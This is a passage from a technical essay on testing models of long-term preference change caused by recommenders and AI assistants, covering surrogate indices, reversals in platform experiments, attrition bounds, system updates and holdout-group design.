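This exaggeration becomes a paradox if later viewing follows a different formula, $Y = -0.5S + 2U$. Heavy early viewing now puts people off the app, but last year's heavy viewers still watched more later because they had more free time. The index predicts a gain of 1.5 hours, when the true effect is a loss of half an hour. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same danger for platforms, where a hidden factor of this kind could make rising engagement look like a good sign while retention falls.

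### How often this happens

The largest published check is *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which examined 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms. It used the first 14 days of a measure to predict each version's average effect on that measure over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the observed effect. If Netflix launched only versions with a statistically significant improvement, the predicted and observed effects would lead to the same decision in about 95 percent of cases. None of the versions launched based on the predictions would have turned out to be significantly harmful.

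The 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds. The index recommended 65 percent of the versions that earned a launch after 63 days, and 79 percent of the versions it recommended had earned one. Those figures are consistent with 95 percent accuracy only if about one version in ten earned a launch, so a company that never launched anything would have been right about 90 percent of the time. The first 14 days also make up 22 percent of the 63-day average.

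Zhang and colleagues argue that the index is still worth using because shorter tests would let Netflix run up to four times as many, and running about 53 percent more tests would make up for the improvements the index missed. That is a good argument for a company that chooses among hundreds of small changes, but it does not help a designer who has one preference-dynamics model to check.

Practitioners are also fairly optimistic about short-term measures. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and long run, and that published examples make reversals look more common than they are. Microsoft researchers found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite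 direction. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself.

They acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce. Platforms tend to stop experiments that go badly at the start, so nobody learns whether those would have recovered. And the reversals that Sigerson and colleagues did find are not scattered at random. Several involve the quality of what people see:

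| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications. | Time spent fell. | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group. |
| Facebook removed some quality checks from one group's ranking, including those against clickbait. | After a month, activity was up on most measures. | After two years, activity was down. |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5 percent. | After three months, watch time was up. |
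| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant. | People put more effort into refining their searches. | People came back less often. |

In the Facebook and YouTube cases, a company that relied on early usage would have chosen the version that people used less in the long run. Facebook's quality experiment gives the most reason to worry about shortening a test, because even a month was too short to get the direction of the effect right.

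Short-term measures can also be wrong about the size of an effect. In Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment, described in the section on holdout groups, an early result would have shown the right direction for the effect on listening but been off by a factor of three.

When Goli and colleagues ignored the random assignment and used statistical adjustments instead, they estimated that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment more ads led more people to subscribe. This matters for surrogates because a company that estimates its index from last year's users also relies on data without random assignment.

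A safeguard against manipulation often needs a short-term measure that predicts the size of a long-term preference change as well as its direction. For example, the penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 depends on how far preferences would naturally have moved. Participants in the workshop said that changes to content ranking can take about a month to have half of their long-term effect on the number of daily users. If such an effect follows the exponential curve that Google fitted to its ad experiments, only about 15 percent of it appears in the first week.

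The evidence that reversals are rare also comes mostly from small changes to products that people already use. Sigerson and colleagues list new products and radical changes among the cases where the simplest surrogates can perform poorly. A test of natural preference change may require such a radical change, because it may involve removing a recommender completely.

### Why a useless surrogate can look good

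A platform can learn an index from past experiments instead of from last year's users. It estimates each experiment's effect on the surrogate and on the long-term outcome, then checks whether the two effects rise together across experiments. Workshop participants preferred this method because the experiments assigned people at random, though it can also mislead.

Suppose that, by chance, the treatment group in one experiment has slightly more enthusiastic users than the control group does. Enthusiastic users are more satisfied after both two weeks and a year, so the estimated treatment effects at both times are too high. If another experiment has more of these users in the control group, both estimates are too low. Because of this correlated measurement error, the two estimates will rise and fall together across many experiments even if no treatment affected anybody.

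A placebo test shows the problem. The platform takes real experiments, randomly reshuffles the treatment labels, and recalculates every effect. The reshuffling removes any true effects, but the estimated effects on the surrogate and the outcome are still strongly related.

We can calculate how misleading this is. Let $\beta$ be the true long-term effect that goes with one unit of effect on the surrogate, and let $b$ be the slope between early and later satisfaction among individual users. If the true effects on the surrogate have variance $\sigma^2_{\text{true}}$ across experiments, and chance adds errors with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, then the slope across a large number of experiments is

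$$\frac{\beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + b\,\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

Suppose the surrogate is useless ($\beta = 0$), $b$ is 0.5, and the two variances are equal. The platform will find a slope of 0.25 and may conclude that the surrogate works. With four times as many users in each experiment, the noise variance falls by three quarters and the slope drops to 0.10. In the placebo test, where all the variation is noise, the slope is 0.5.

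Splitting each experiment solves much of the problem. The platform randomly divides the users in half, then estimates the effect on the surrogate from one half and the effect on the long-term outcome from the other. The chance errors in the two halves are unrelated, so a useless surrogate will show a slope of about zero.

A shortage of experiments is harder to fix. An index with ten early measures requires at least ten long experiments, and Sigerson and colleagues report that many organizations have too few relevant ones. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) shows that learning from the average results of many experiments relaxes both the surrogacy and comparability assumptions, because the relationship between early and long-term measures no longer has to hold for individual users. But this method also needs at least as many experiments as early measures, and typically many more.

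### What happens when teams optimize a surrogate

A surrogate can predict well for years and then fail because people start trying to improve it directly. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where activity on day 7 had predicted activity on day 60. A team could raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification that day. People had previously returned on day 7 because they liked the product, but many would then return because of the notification, and there is little reason to expect them back on day 60.

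Athey and colleagues describe a similar failure with advertisements. In data on informative ads, people who click are more likely to buy, so clicks seem to be a good surrogate for purchases. But a clickbait ad gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error, until someone finds a way to increase that time without increasing purchases.

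Comparability fails in both cases because the surrogate rises for a reason that was rare in the past data. A recommender trained to maximize a surrogate index would be especially likely to cause this, since training rewards anything that raises the index. A company should therefore avoid training a system on the same surrogate it uses to check that system.

Workshop participants thought that, even when nobody deliberately optimizes for it, an index works only for experiments like those it was learned from. One learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading about changes to ranking, and any index can go out of date. The participants concluded that nobody can validate a surrogate without running some long experiments. A few are enough to check an index, but learning one takes many more.

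Experiments used to check a surrogate also need to be large. Chen reanalyzed an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, hiding some of the outcomes and predicting the effect from early signals. The surrogate index was off by 24.9 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2 percent of the time. A statistical test designed to detect this problem did so in only 11 percent of the trials. In an advertising experiment with 14 million users, the same kind of problem was easy to detect. A company that finds no problem in one medium-sized experiment therefore has very little evidence that its surrogate is reliable.

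### Methods for confounded or noisy surrogates

Several methods published or tested in 2026 need weaker assumptions than the standard index. Chen recommends one called PPI++, which uses the surrogate to sharpen a direct measurement instead of replacing it. The company observes the long-term outcome for a random part of the experiment and the surrogate for everyone. Its estimate is

$$\hat\tau = \hat\tau_{\text{observed}} + \lambda\,(\hat\tau_{\text{predicted, everyone}} - \hat\tau_{\text{predicted, observed part}}),$$

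where $\lambda$ is a weight that depends on how well the surrogate predicts the outcome.

In the example of the surrogate paradox, suppose the company measures satisfaction after a year for a random fifth of users and finds an effect of −0.03. The index predicts 0.12 for that fifth and 0.10 for everyone, which suggests the fifth happened to respond slightly better than average. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected estimate is $-0.03 + (0.10 - 0.12) = -0.05$. The index still predicts the wrong sign, but its error appears in both predictions and cancels.

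With this method, the company would still have to wait a year, but the test could cost less because the company could survey only some users about their preferences and use everyone's viewing records to make the estimate more precise. The surveyed users must be a random sample of everyone in the experiment, and they probably aren't when only 3 percent of people answer, as in Facebook's no-ads group.

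*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) presents a method for dealing with hidden factors such as free time. It needs two additional measures that carry information about the hidden factor. The first must be unrelated to the long-term outcome once we know the early measures, the background facts and the hidden factor. The second must be unrelated to the treatment and the early measures once we know the background facts and the hidden factor. The method compares the two to separate the influence of the hidden factor from that of the early measures.

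One test of the new method used Job Corps, an American training program for disadvantaged young people. The randomized trial showed that the program raised weekly earnings in the fourth year by $15.30. A standard index based on employment and earnings in the second and third years predicted a rise of $7.05, possibly because trainees earned less while they were in training, and low early earnings usually indicate low later earnings. The new method, which used a high-school equivalency certificate and having English as a first language as additional measures, predicted $16.43.

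This is close to the truth, but the margin of error runs from about $1 to $32, so the result could be partly luck. A designer studying preferences would also have to find two suitable measures, and could not confirm from short-term data that the measures met the conditions.

Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, deal with surrogates that are imprecise. They assume that a treatment changes a person's hidden state, which determines both the long-term outcome and a large number of early behaviors such as clicks and purchases. Each behavior is a noisy sign of the state. In the simplest case, with $k$ equally noisy behaviors, an ordinary index recovers this fraction of the true effect:

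$$\frac{k\sigma_S^2}{k\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the hidden state and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, one behavior recovers half of the effect and nine recover 90 percent. With many behaviors and several hidden states, Lal and colleagues found that methods that shrink the weights worked much better than picking the behaviors with the largest weights.

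They suggest thinking of the hidden state as a person's "preference state", and their approach assumes that the treatment affects clicks only by changing that state. But a recommender also affects clicks by changing the menu. If a new menu raises all nine behaviors at once, averaging them will not remove the error.

Hung and Chen's method and Lal and colleagues' method both assume that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate or hidden state. Neither could have corrected for the boredom in the worked example. PPI++ could have, but only because it uses the real outcome, which means waiting for it.

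### What a surrogate for preference change would need

The platform studies predict activity, retention and revenue, and a system that changes what people want may raise all three. Suppose the app gradually turns Ana into a fan of political commentary, which it has plenty of. She watches more, stays longer and sees more ads. This would look like a success on a surrogate that predicted her retention perfectly. Usage can also differ from what people value, as it seemed to in Facebook's no-ads group.

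So the company must first choose a different long-term outcome, such as what people pick from a fixed menu a year after they join. The natural surrogate is what they pick from the same menu after one or three months. This is an early measurement of the same outcome, a kind of surrogate that platforms find hard to improve on, and it avoids the problem of different menus.

An index of short-term measures could miss slow influences. On X, for example, the algorithm probably kept influencing people after they stopped using it, through the accounts they had followed while using it. Two people might make the same choices after a month but follow different accounts, and their preferences might later diverge. The index should therefore include what people have accumulated, such as followed accounts and new friends, as well as their current choices.

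Unlike a job-training program, which ends, a recommender keeps influencing people after the early measurement. Its influence in months 4 to 12 cannot have acted through a choice made in month 3. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent change to a service violates the classical surrogacy assumption for this reason. An index might still work if the ratio of early to late effects usually stays the same, but only long experiments can test whether it does.

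Comparability is also doubtful when the company predicts the preferences of a holdout group. Suppose that app users whose interest in politics is 10 points above average after three months are still 8 points above average after a year, because the recommender keeps showing them political posts. On a chronological feed, users with the same interest at three months might be only 4 points above average after a year. An index learned from the app's ordinary users would then predict twice as much lasting interest in the holdout group as there really is. If the company used that prediction as the natural level, it would underestimate the recommender's influence.

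An index that predicts a holdout member's later preferences from early ones is itself a simple model of preference change. Using it to check another model only shows whether the two agree, and they may share the same errors if the company fitted both to records of users who had the recommender. The comparison counts as a test only if the index has already correctly predicted the later preferences of people who actually stayed on the baseline.

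Early data can still expose a bad model without a surrogate. A model that forecasts preferences after a year can also forecast them after one month and after three months, and the company can compare those forecasts with the holdout group's actual choices. If the model is badly wrong at three months, its forecasts for the rest of the year deserve little trust. Accurate early forecasts would be weaker evidence in the model's favor, because preferences may have changed so little by then that a forecast of no change would also do well.

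The Netflix study and the practitioners' paper give no example of a surrogate checked against later preferences, and Lal and colleagues tried their method only on simulated data and the GAIN program. The month-long trial of warm and distant AI companions suggests why such a check is necessary. The warm versions lost much of their appeal but still left people wanting more AI companionship. A designer who used liking as the surrogate might have concluded that the influence was wearing off.

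A company could properly test the index if it had several year-long experiments in which it measured preferences after one month, three months and a year. It would learn the index from all but one of the experiments, predict the effect after a year in the remaining one, and repeat this for each experiment in turn. The index would have to predict better than two simple forecasts: that the effect after a year is zero, and that it is the same as after three months. Some of the experiments would have to compare the system with the chosen baseline, because an index that works for small changes in ranking may not work for people who have no recommender.

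Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. A similar library for preferences could save later designers from waiting a year, but someone would first have to run the long experiments to fill it.

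## What goes wrong when a test lasts months or years

Long experiments have problems that a two-week test mostly avoids and that adding more participants doesn't solve. The company replaces its system during the test, participants leave, and the world around them changes.

### The system changes during the test

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). At that rate, a two-year test would span about 60 releases. At the slower pace reported in Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), it would still span nearly 30. Google DeepMind's latest model, Neon, replaced an earlier one in the Gemini app (Constantin, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, 2026). Users wouldn't each get every release, but none would keep the same assistant for the whole test.

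Sigerson and colleagues therefore write a user's outcome as

$$Y(Z_1, Z_2, \ldots, Z_t),$$

where $Z_t$ is the version the user has in period $t$. For a holdout member, every $Z$ is 0.

Suppose Ana's app runs version A for a year, then B for six months and C for six months. Every three months on A raises the share of users who prefer politics by 3 points, while three months on B lowers it by 1 and three months on C raises it by 1. If these changes last, the exposed group ends up 12 − 2 + 2 = 12 points above the holdout group. That figure correctly measures the effect of getting A, B and C in that order, but no future user will have that history. Among users who join now and keep C for two years, the share would rise by 8 points.

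Even the 8 depends on assuming that the versions' effects add up. Perhaps C interests people in politics only if A has already made them curious. New users would then hardly respond to C, and the two-year result would not show this. Sigerson and colleagues list the effect of the final version as an open problem. They add that an algorithm that learns from its users keeps changing even when engineers don't modify it.

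*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pinning, or keeping participants on one version throughout. This works well for a month, but after two years the company would have tested a version it no longer offered to anyone else, and the participants would have missed two years of improvements, possibly including safety fixes.

A better response is to ask which findings still hold after the system is updated. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) address this question in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, using the example of Medly, an AI tutor that they tested for four weeks in English schools. They argue that an update does not always create a new treatment. The underlying model may change quickly, while functions such as adaptive practice change more slowly and the teaching aims more slowly still.

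Some parts of a preference-dynamics model also go out of date faster than others. The natural part predicts $Y(0, 0, \ldots, 0)$, which doesn't involve any version of the system, so new releases don't make that part outdated. A change in the baseline still can, for instance if people without Ana's app use a rival that has rebuilt its recommender.

What the model has learned about people's response to the system is more likely to stop holding when the system changes. For a video app, some of it may carry over, because a new recommender mainly changes which videos people see, and the designer can run it to find out which ones it shows. If the model has correctly learned how political videos affect people, it can use the new menus of videos to predict the response. A new chatbot, though, may talk to people in ways that nobody in the old data experienced. In the month-long companion trial, the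 warm and distant versions were built on the same AI but had different effects on how much people wanted companionship from AI. A designer should validate the two parts separately and expect to retest the response after every major release.

### People leave

If 90 percent of the remaining participants stay each month, 28 percent are left after a year ($0.9^{12}$) and 8 percent after two. To finish with the 17,400 people per group needed to detect the small difference discussed earlier, the company would have to start with about 62,000 per group for a one-year test and 218,000 for a two-year test.

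Some trials lose people faster. Of the 929 students who took Harrison and colleagues' first test, 30.7 percent did not take the second one four weeks later. The loss was 33.2 percent in the control group and 27.7 percent in the group with the AI tutor.

Unequal losses are an obvious warning sign, but equal losses can be just as misleading if people leave because their preferences have changed. In this example, the system has no average effect:

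| | Holdout group | Exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 people | 1,000 people |
| Prefer politics after a year | 400 | 400 |
| Leave before the survey | 200 politics fans, bored by a feed with little politics | 200 cooking fans, tired of a feed full of politics |
| Answer the survey | 800 | 800 |
| Prefer politics, among those who answer | 200 (25%) | 400 (50%) |

Both groups lose 20 percent of their participants, yet the survey shows an effect of 25 points. The survey also measures the natural share as 25 percent instead of 40, so a perfect forecast of natural preference change would appear to be off by 15 points.

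The AI evaluator METR (2026) pays software developers to do some tasks with AI and others without. In its second experiment, which began in August 2025, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse. METR was studying speed, but in a study of preferences, the missing developers would be the ones whose growing attachment to AI the researchers wanted to measure.

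### Putting bounds on the missing answers

Without assumptions about why people leave, the data do not determine the average effect, as *Revisiting the Analysis of Matched-Pair and Stratified Experiments* (2022) explains. Researchers can still calculate a range by filling in the missing answers with the most extreme possibilities. If a share $r$ of a group answers, and a share $p$ of those prefer politics, then

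$$rp \;\le\; \text{true share} \;\le\; rp + (1-r).$$

In the example, the true share is between 20 and 40 percent in the holdout group and between 40 and 60 percent in the exposed group. The effect is therefore between 0 and 40 points, a range that includes the true effect. But each group's range is as wide as the share of people missing from it. With only 28 percent of people remaining after a year, each group's range would be 72 points wide, and hardly any forecast could fail the test.

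Lee bounds give a narrower range by assuming monotonicity, which here means that exposure makes some people stay but never makes anyone leave. Suppose 900 of 1,000 exposed users answer and 450 of them prefer politics, while 800 of 1,000 holdout members answer and 240 of them prefer politics. Under monotonicity, about 100 of the exposed users who answered would have left if they had been in the holdout group. The researchers can't identify these 100 people, so they calculate the share who prefer politics twice, once after removing 100 politics fans and once after removing 100 cooking fans instead. The share among the remaining 800 is between 44 and 56 percent, compared with 30 percent in the holdout group. The effect on people who would have answered in either group is therefore between 14 and 26 percentage points.

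*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) uses these bounds because dropout differed between groups. In its first experiment, 32 people dropped out when the AI tried to debunk a conspiracy theory, compared with 3 of those who discussed something irrelevant and none of those who read a list of facts.

For preference change, though, monotonicity is a risky assumption. It fails in the earlier example because the recommender drives away cooking fans and keeps politics fans. When both groups lose the same number of people, as they do there, Lee's method removes nobody, so it would report an effect of exactly 25 points, with no range.

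Ghanem, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes*, use people's answers from before the experiment to correct for attrition. Their method places no restriction on how the treatment affects who responds, but it needs assumptions about how the outcome behaves. A preference-dynamics model is a theory of how the outcome behaves, so the designer could end up assuming part of what the test was supposed to check.

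It may be better to spend money finding some of the people who left. The company could pick 50 of the 200 missing holdout members at random and pay them well to answer one question. If all 50 reply and prefer politics, the corrected share is $0.8 \times 25 + 0.2 \times 100 = 40$ percent. If only 40 reply, the answers still missing represent 4 percent of the group instead of 20, and the range shrinks accordingly. The company needs permission to contact people after they close their accounts, and should get it at sign-up.

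Some comparisons are unfair even when no answers are missing. Many models predict monthly rates, such as the share of remaining cooking fans who switch to politics. *Bounds On Treatment Effects On Transitions* (Vikström, Ridder and Weidner, 2017) shows that a randomized experiment determines the average effect on such a rate only at the start, because people then leave the original state at different speeds.

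Suppose half of all cooking fans can be persuaded to switch to another interest and the rest never switch. Each month, 50 percent of the remaining persuadable fans switch if they are exposed to the recommender, compared with 10 percent in the holdout group. In January, 25 percent of all exposed fans switch, compared with 5 percent of the holdout group. By July, almost all the persuadable fans in the exposed group have already switched, so only 0.8 percent of its remaining cooking fans switch that month, compared with 3.5 percent in the holdout group. A researcher who compared only the July rates would conclude that the recommender protects people's interest in cooking. Comparing the total share of each original group that has switched since the start avoids this mistake.

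### What a holdout group corrects for

Because people in the two groups live through the same events, comparing the groups removes some problems from the estimate of the treatment effect, but those problems still affect a test of the natural forecast.

| What changes or goes wrong | Estimated treatment effect | Test of the natural forecast |
|---|---|---|
| An event moves both groups equally | Unaffected | The shift counts as forecast error |
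| An event moves exposed users more | Holds only for periods with such events | The holdout group's shift counts as error |
| The company updates its system | Describes a mixture of versions | Unaffected, apart from spillovers |
| Later users differ from those enrolled | May not apply to them | May not apply to them |
| Heavy users are over-represented | Not corrected | Not corrected |
| People leave because of what they now want | Not corrected | Not corrected |

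An unexpected election might make everyone more interested in politics. A designer could fairly say that no model would have predicted this, but a good model should still allow for surprises by giving a calibrated range, such as 25 to 40 percent of people preferring politics.

Heavy users are over-represented when a test enrolls whoever opens the app, a problem Sigerson and colleagues call activity bias. Suppose half of all users open the app daily and the other half open it on one random day a month. If a test enrolls everyone who opens the app on a particular day, 97 percent of its participants will be daily users. Enrolling for two weeks reduces that to 68 percent. Random assignment makes the test's groups comparable, but it doesn't add the people who didn't open the app during enrollment. Enrolling people when they create an account avoids the problem.

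Turnover can mislead even a company that counts everybody. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, models an app that gains users at a steady rate and loses them sooner if its recommendations are poor. In one simulation, a new algorithm greatly improves recommendations for one type of user and makes them slightly worse for another, larger type. The number of users rises at first and stays above its old level until the seventh period, so the new algorithm would have looked better in an early test. By Ma's formulas, the number then settles about 3.5 percent below where it started.

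Turnover can also change the average preferences of an app's users when nobody's preferences have changed, for example if cooking fans leave and politics fans stay. A holdout group enrolled at sign-up guards against mistaking turnover for preference change if the company follows everyone, including the people who quit.

### Who is still unexposed

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one in seven people alive. The billions who remain are not a random sample, because many are small children or have no internet access, and others have decided against using AI. The preferences that AI refusers develop may be a poor guide to what AI enthusiasts would have come to want without it.

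People who avoid chatbots may also encounter AI without choosing to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that AI in search engines and online content can reach an experiment's control group.

It may soon be impossible in many countries to recruit people who resemble ordinary users but have never been exposed to AI assistants. A company could still withhold a single new feature from some users, as the section on holdout groups suggested, because no member of the public has used a new product or feature before it launches.

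### One five-year score every five years

One-month forecasts can be scored twelve times a year, but a five-year forecast made today can't be scored until December 2031. Following a million people instead of a thousand does not help much, because they all live through the same five years.

Let $\sigma_s$ be the typical size of the forecast error caused by shared events, and $\sigma_i$ the typical variation between individuals. The error in a forecast of the average of $n$ people then has a typical size of

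$$\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_i^2/n}.$$

If shared events typically move the share of people who prefer politics by 3 points over five years, and individual variation is 49 points, as it is when 40 percent prefer politics, then the error is 3.4 points with 1,000 people. Increasing the sample to a million reduces it only to 3.0. Averaging over nine separate five-year periods would reduce the part caused by shared events to 1 point, but would take 45 years. *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* (2015) makes the more general point that when shared events affect the data, researchers usually cannot recover a model's parameters from differences between people alone and also need data from many periods.

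The earlier result, that about 130 holdout members were enough to show that one forecast scored better than another, holds only for the year of the test. A model that always predicts growing interest in politics will score better than its rival in a year with a dramatic election, but may score worse the next year.

Using groups in several countries would help, since they would not all experience the same events. Old panel surveys cover more five-year periods than any new experiment could soon provide, but those periods are all from earlier decades.

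### Starting new groups and retiring old results

A company could start a new holdout group and a new exposed group every January. Each pair would reflect that year's users and versions, and new participants would replace those who had left. Harrison and colleagues recommend something similar for AI tutors, repeating short randomized trials with new students and versions, then combining the results. Short trials suit measuring the response to a system, which needs frequent retesting, but combining four-week trials can't show the effect of two years of exposure.

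If the company started a new group every year, it would get a new five-year score every year from the fifth year onward. But groups that start a year apart share four of their five years. Suppose each year brings one independent shock of the same typical size, with a lasting effect. Six groups would complete a five-year test within ten years, but the average of their errors would be only as informative about shared shocks as 1.6 independent tests. Running two groups one after the other would do slightly better, because the six overlapping groups count the middle years several times.

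Overlapping groups are still worth having because they would let the company compare, in any given year, people in their first year on the baseline with people in their fourth. Both groups would experience the same election, so a difference between them could not come from the election alone. It could come from time on the baseline or from differences between the people who joined in each year.

The designer can also register forecasts for one month, three months, a year and five years on the same day, and then check how errors grow. If a model makes an error of $\delta$ in each month and a fraction $\rho$ of the existing error carries over to the next month, the error after $h$ months is

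$$\delta\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \cdots + \rho^{h-1}).$$

Two models that are each off by 0.2 points after one month can be very different after five years:

| Forecast length | Every error lasts ($\rho = 1$) | Errors fade ($\rho = 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 3 months | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 years | 12.0 | 1.0 |

The early figures are too similar to tell apart without a large sample. Distinguishing 2.4 from 0.9 after a year takes about 8,700 answers. One surprising year could also produce a gap of that size, so the designer would want to see the same pattern in groups that started at different times. Kiley and Vaisey found that most changes in political and social attitudes fade, which gives some hope that errors in forecasts of natural change will fade too.

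In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023), Huang, Wang and colleagues tested step-by-step forecasts on two long experiments at the social network WeChat, each with over a million users. They hid the later part of each experiment, predicted it from the earlier part, and compared the predictions with the actual results. Their method reduced bias by 59.8 percent on average compared with two simpler methods, one of which assumed the effect would stay constant. They were predicting how product updates affected the company's metrics, but a designer could use the same check on a holdout group's preferences.

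Every validation should have an expiry date. The record of a passed test would name the version, the baseline, the enrollment dates and the longest forecast the company scored. The result on how users respond to the system would lapse at the next major release, and the result on natural change after a fixed time, or sooner if errors in the newest holdout group exceeded a limit. The company should register that limit along with the forecasts, because it will be tempted to relax the limit once a popular product depends on it.

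Under such a rule, a version that lasts two months can never have a current two-year validation of its effects. A designer would have to combine a long test of natural change with short tests of the response, and allow a wide margin for whatever the short tests miss.

### Is it worth waiting?

A company may feel that a two-year test is pointless because the assistant being tested will be gone by the end, and in the meantime people will have used dozens of other versions without a tested safeguard. Harrison and colleagues worry that when evidence comes too late, schools will rely on usage figures and commercial claims instead.

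This is a good reason not to spend two years measuring the effects of one version, but a much weaker reason not to measure natural change, since those results remain useful for later versions. The company can also deploy its safeguard before the test ends, using the model provisionally, with wide margins of error, and correcting it as each score arrives. A company that started a holdout group in December 2024 would have two-year results now.

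Short tests cannot fully replace long ones because an effect can reverse after the first month, as it did when Facebook removed some quality checks.

But starting early does not protect people who use the system before the results come in. If an assistant can permanently change what people want within six months, a two-year test will detect the change too late to prevent it. The company would have to limit the release while it waits, for example by offering the assistant to fewer people at first and expanding only if the three-month and six-month results look safe.
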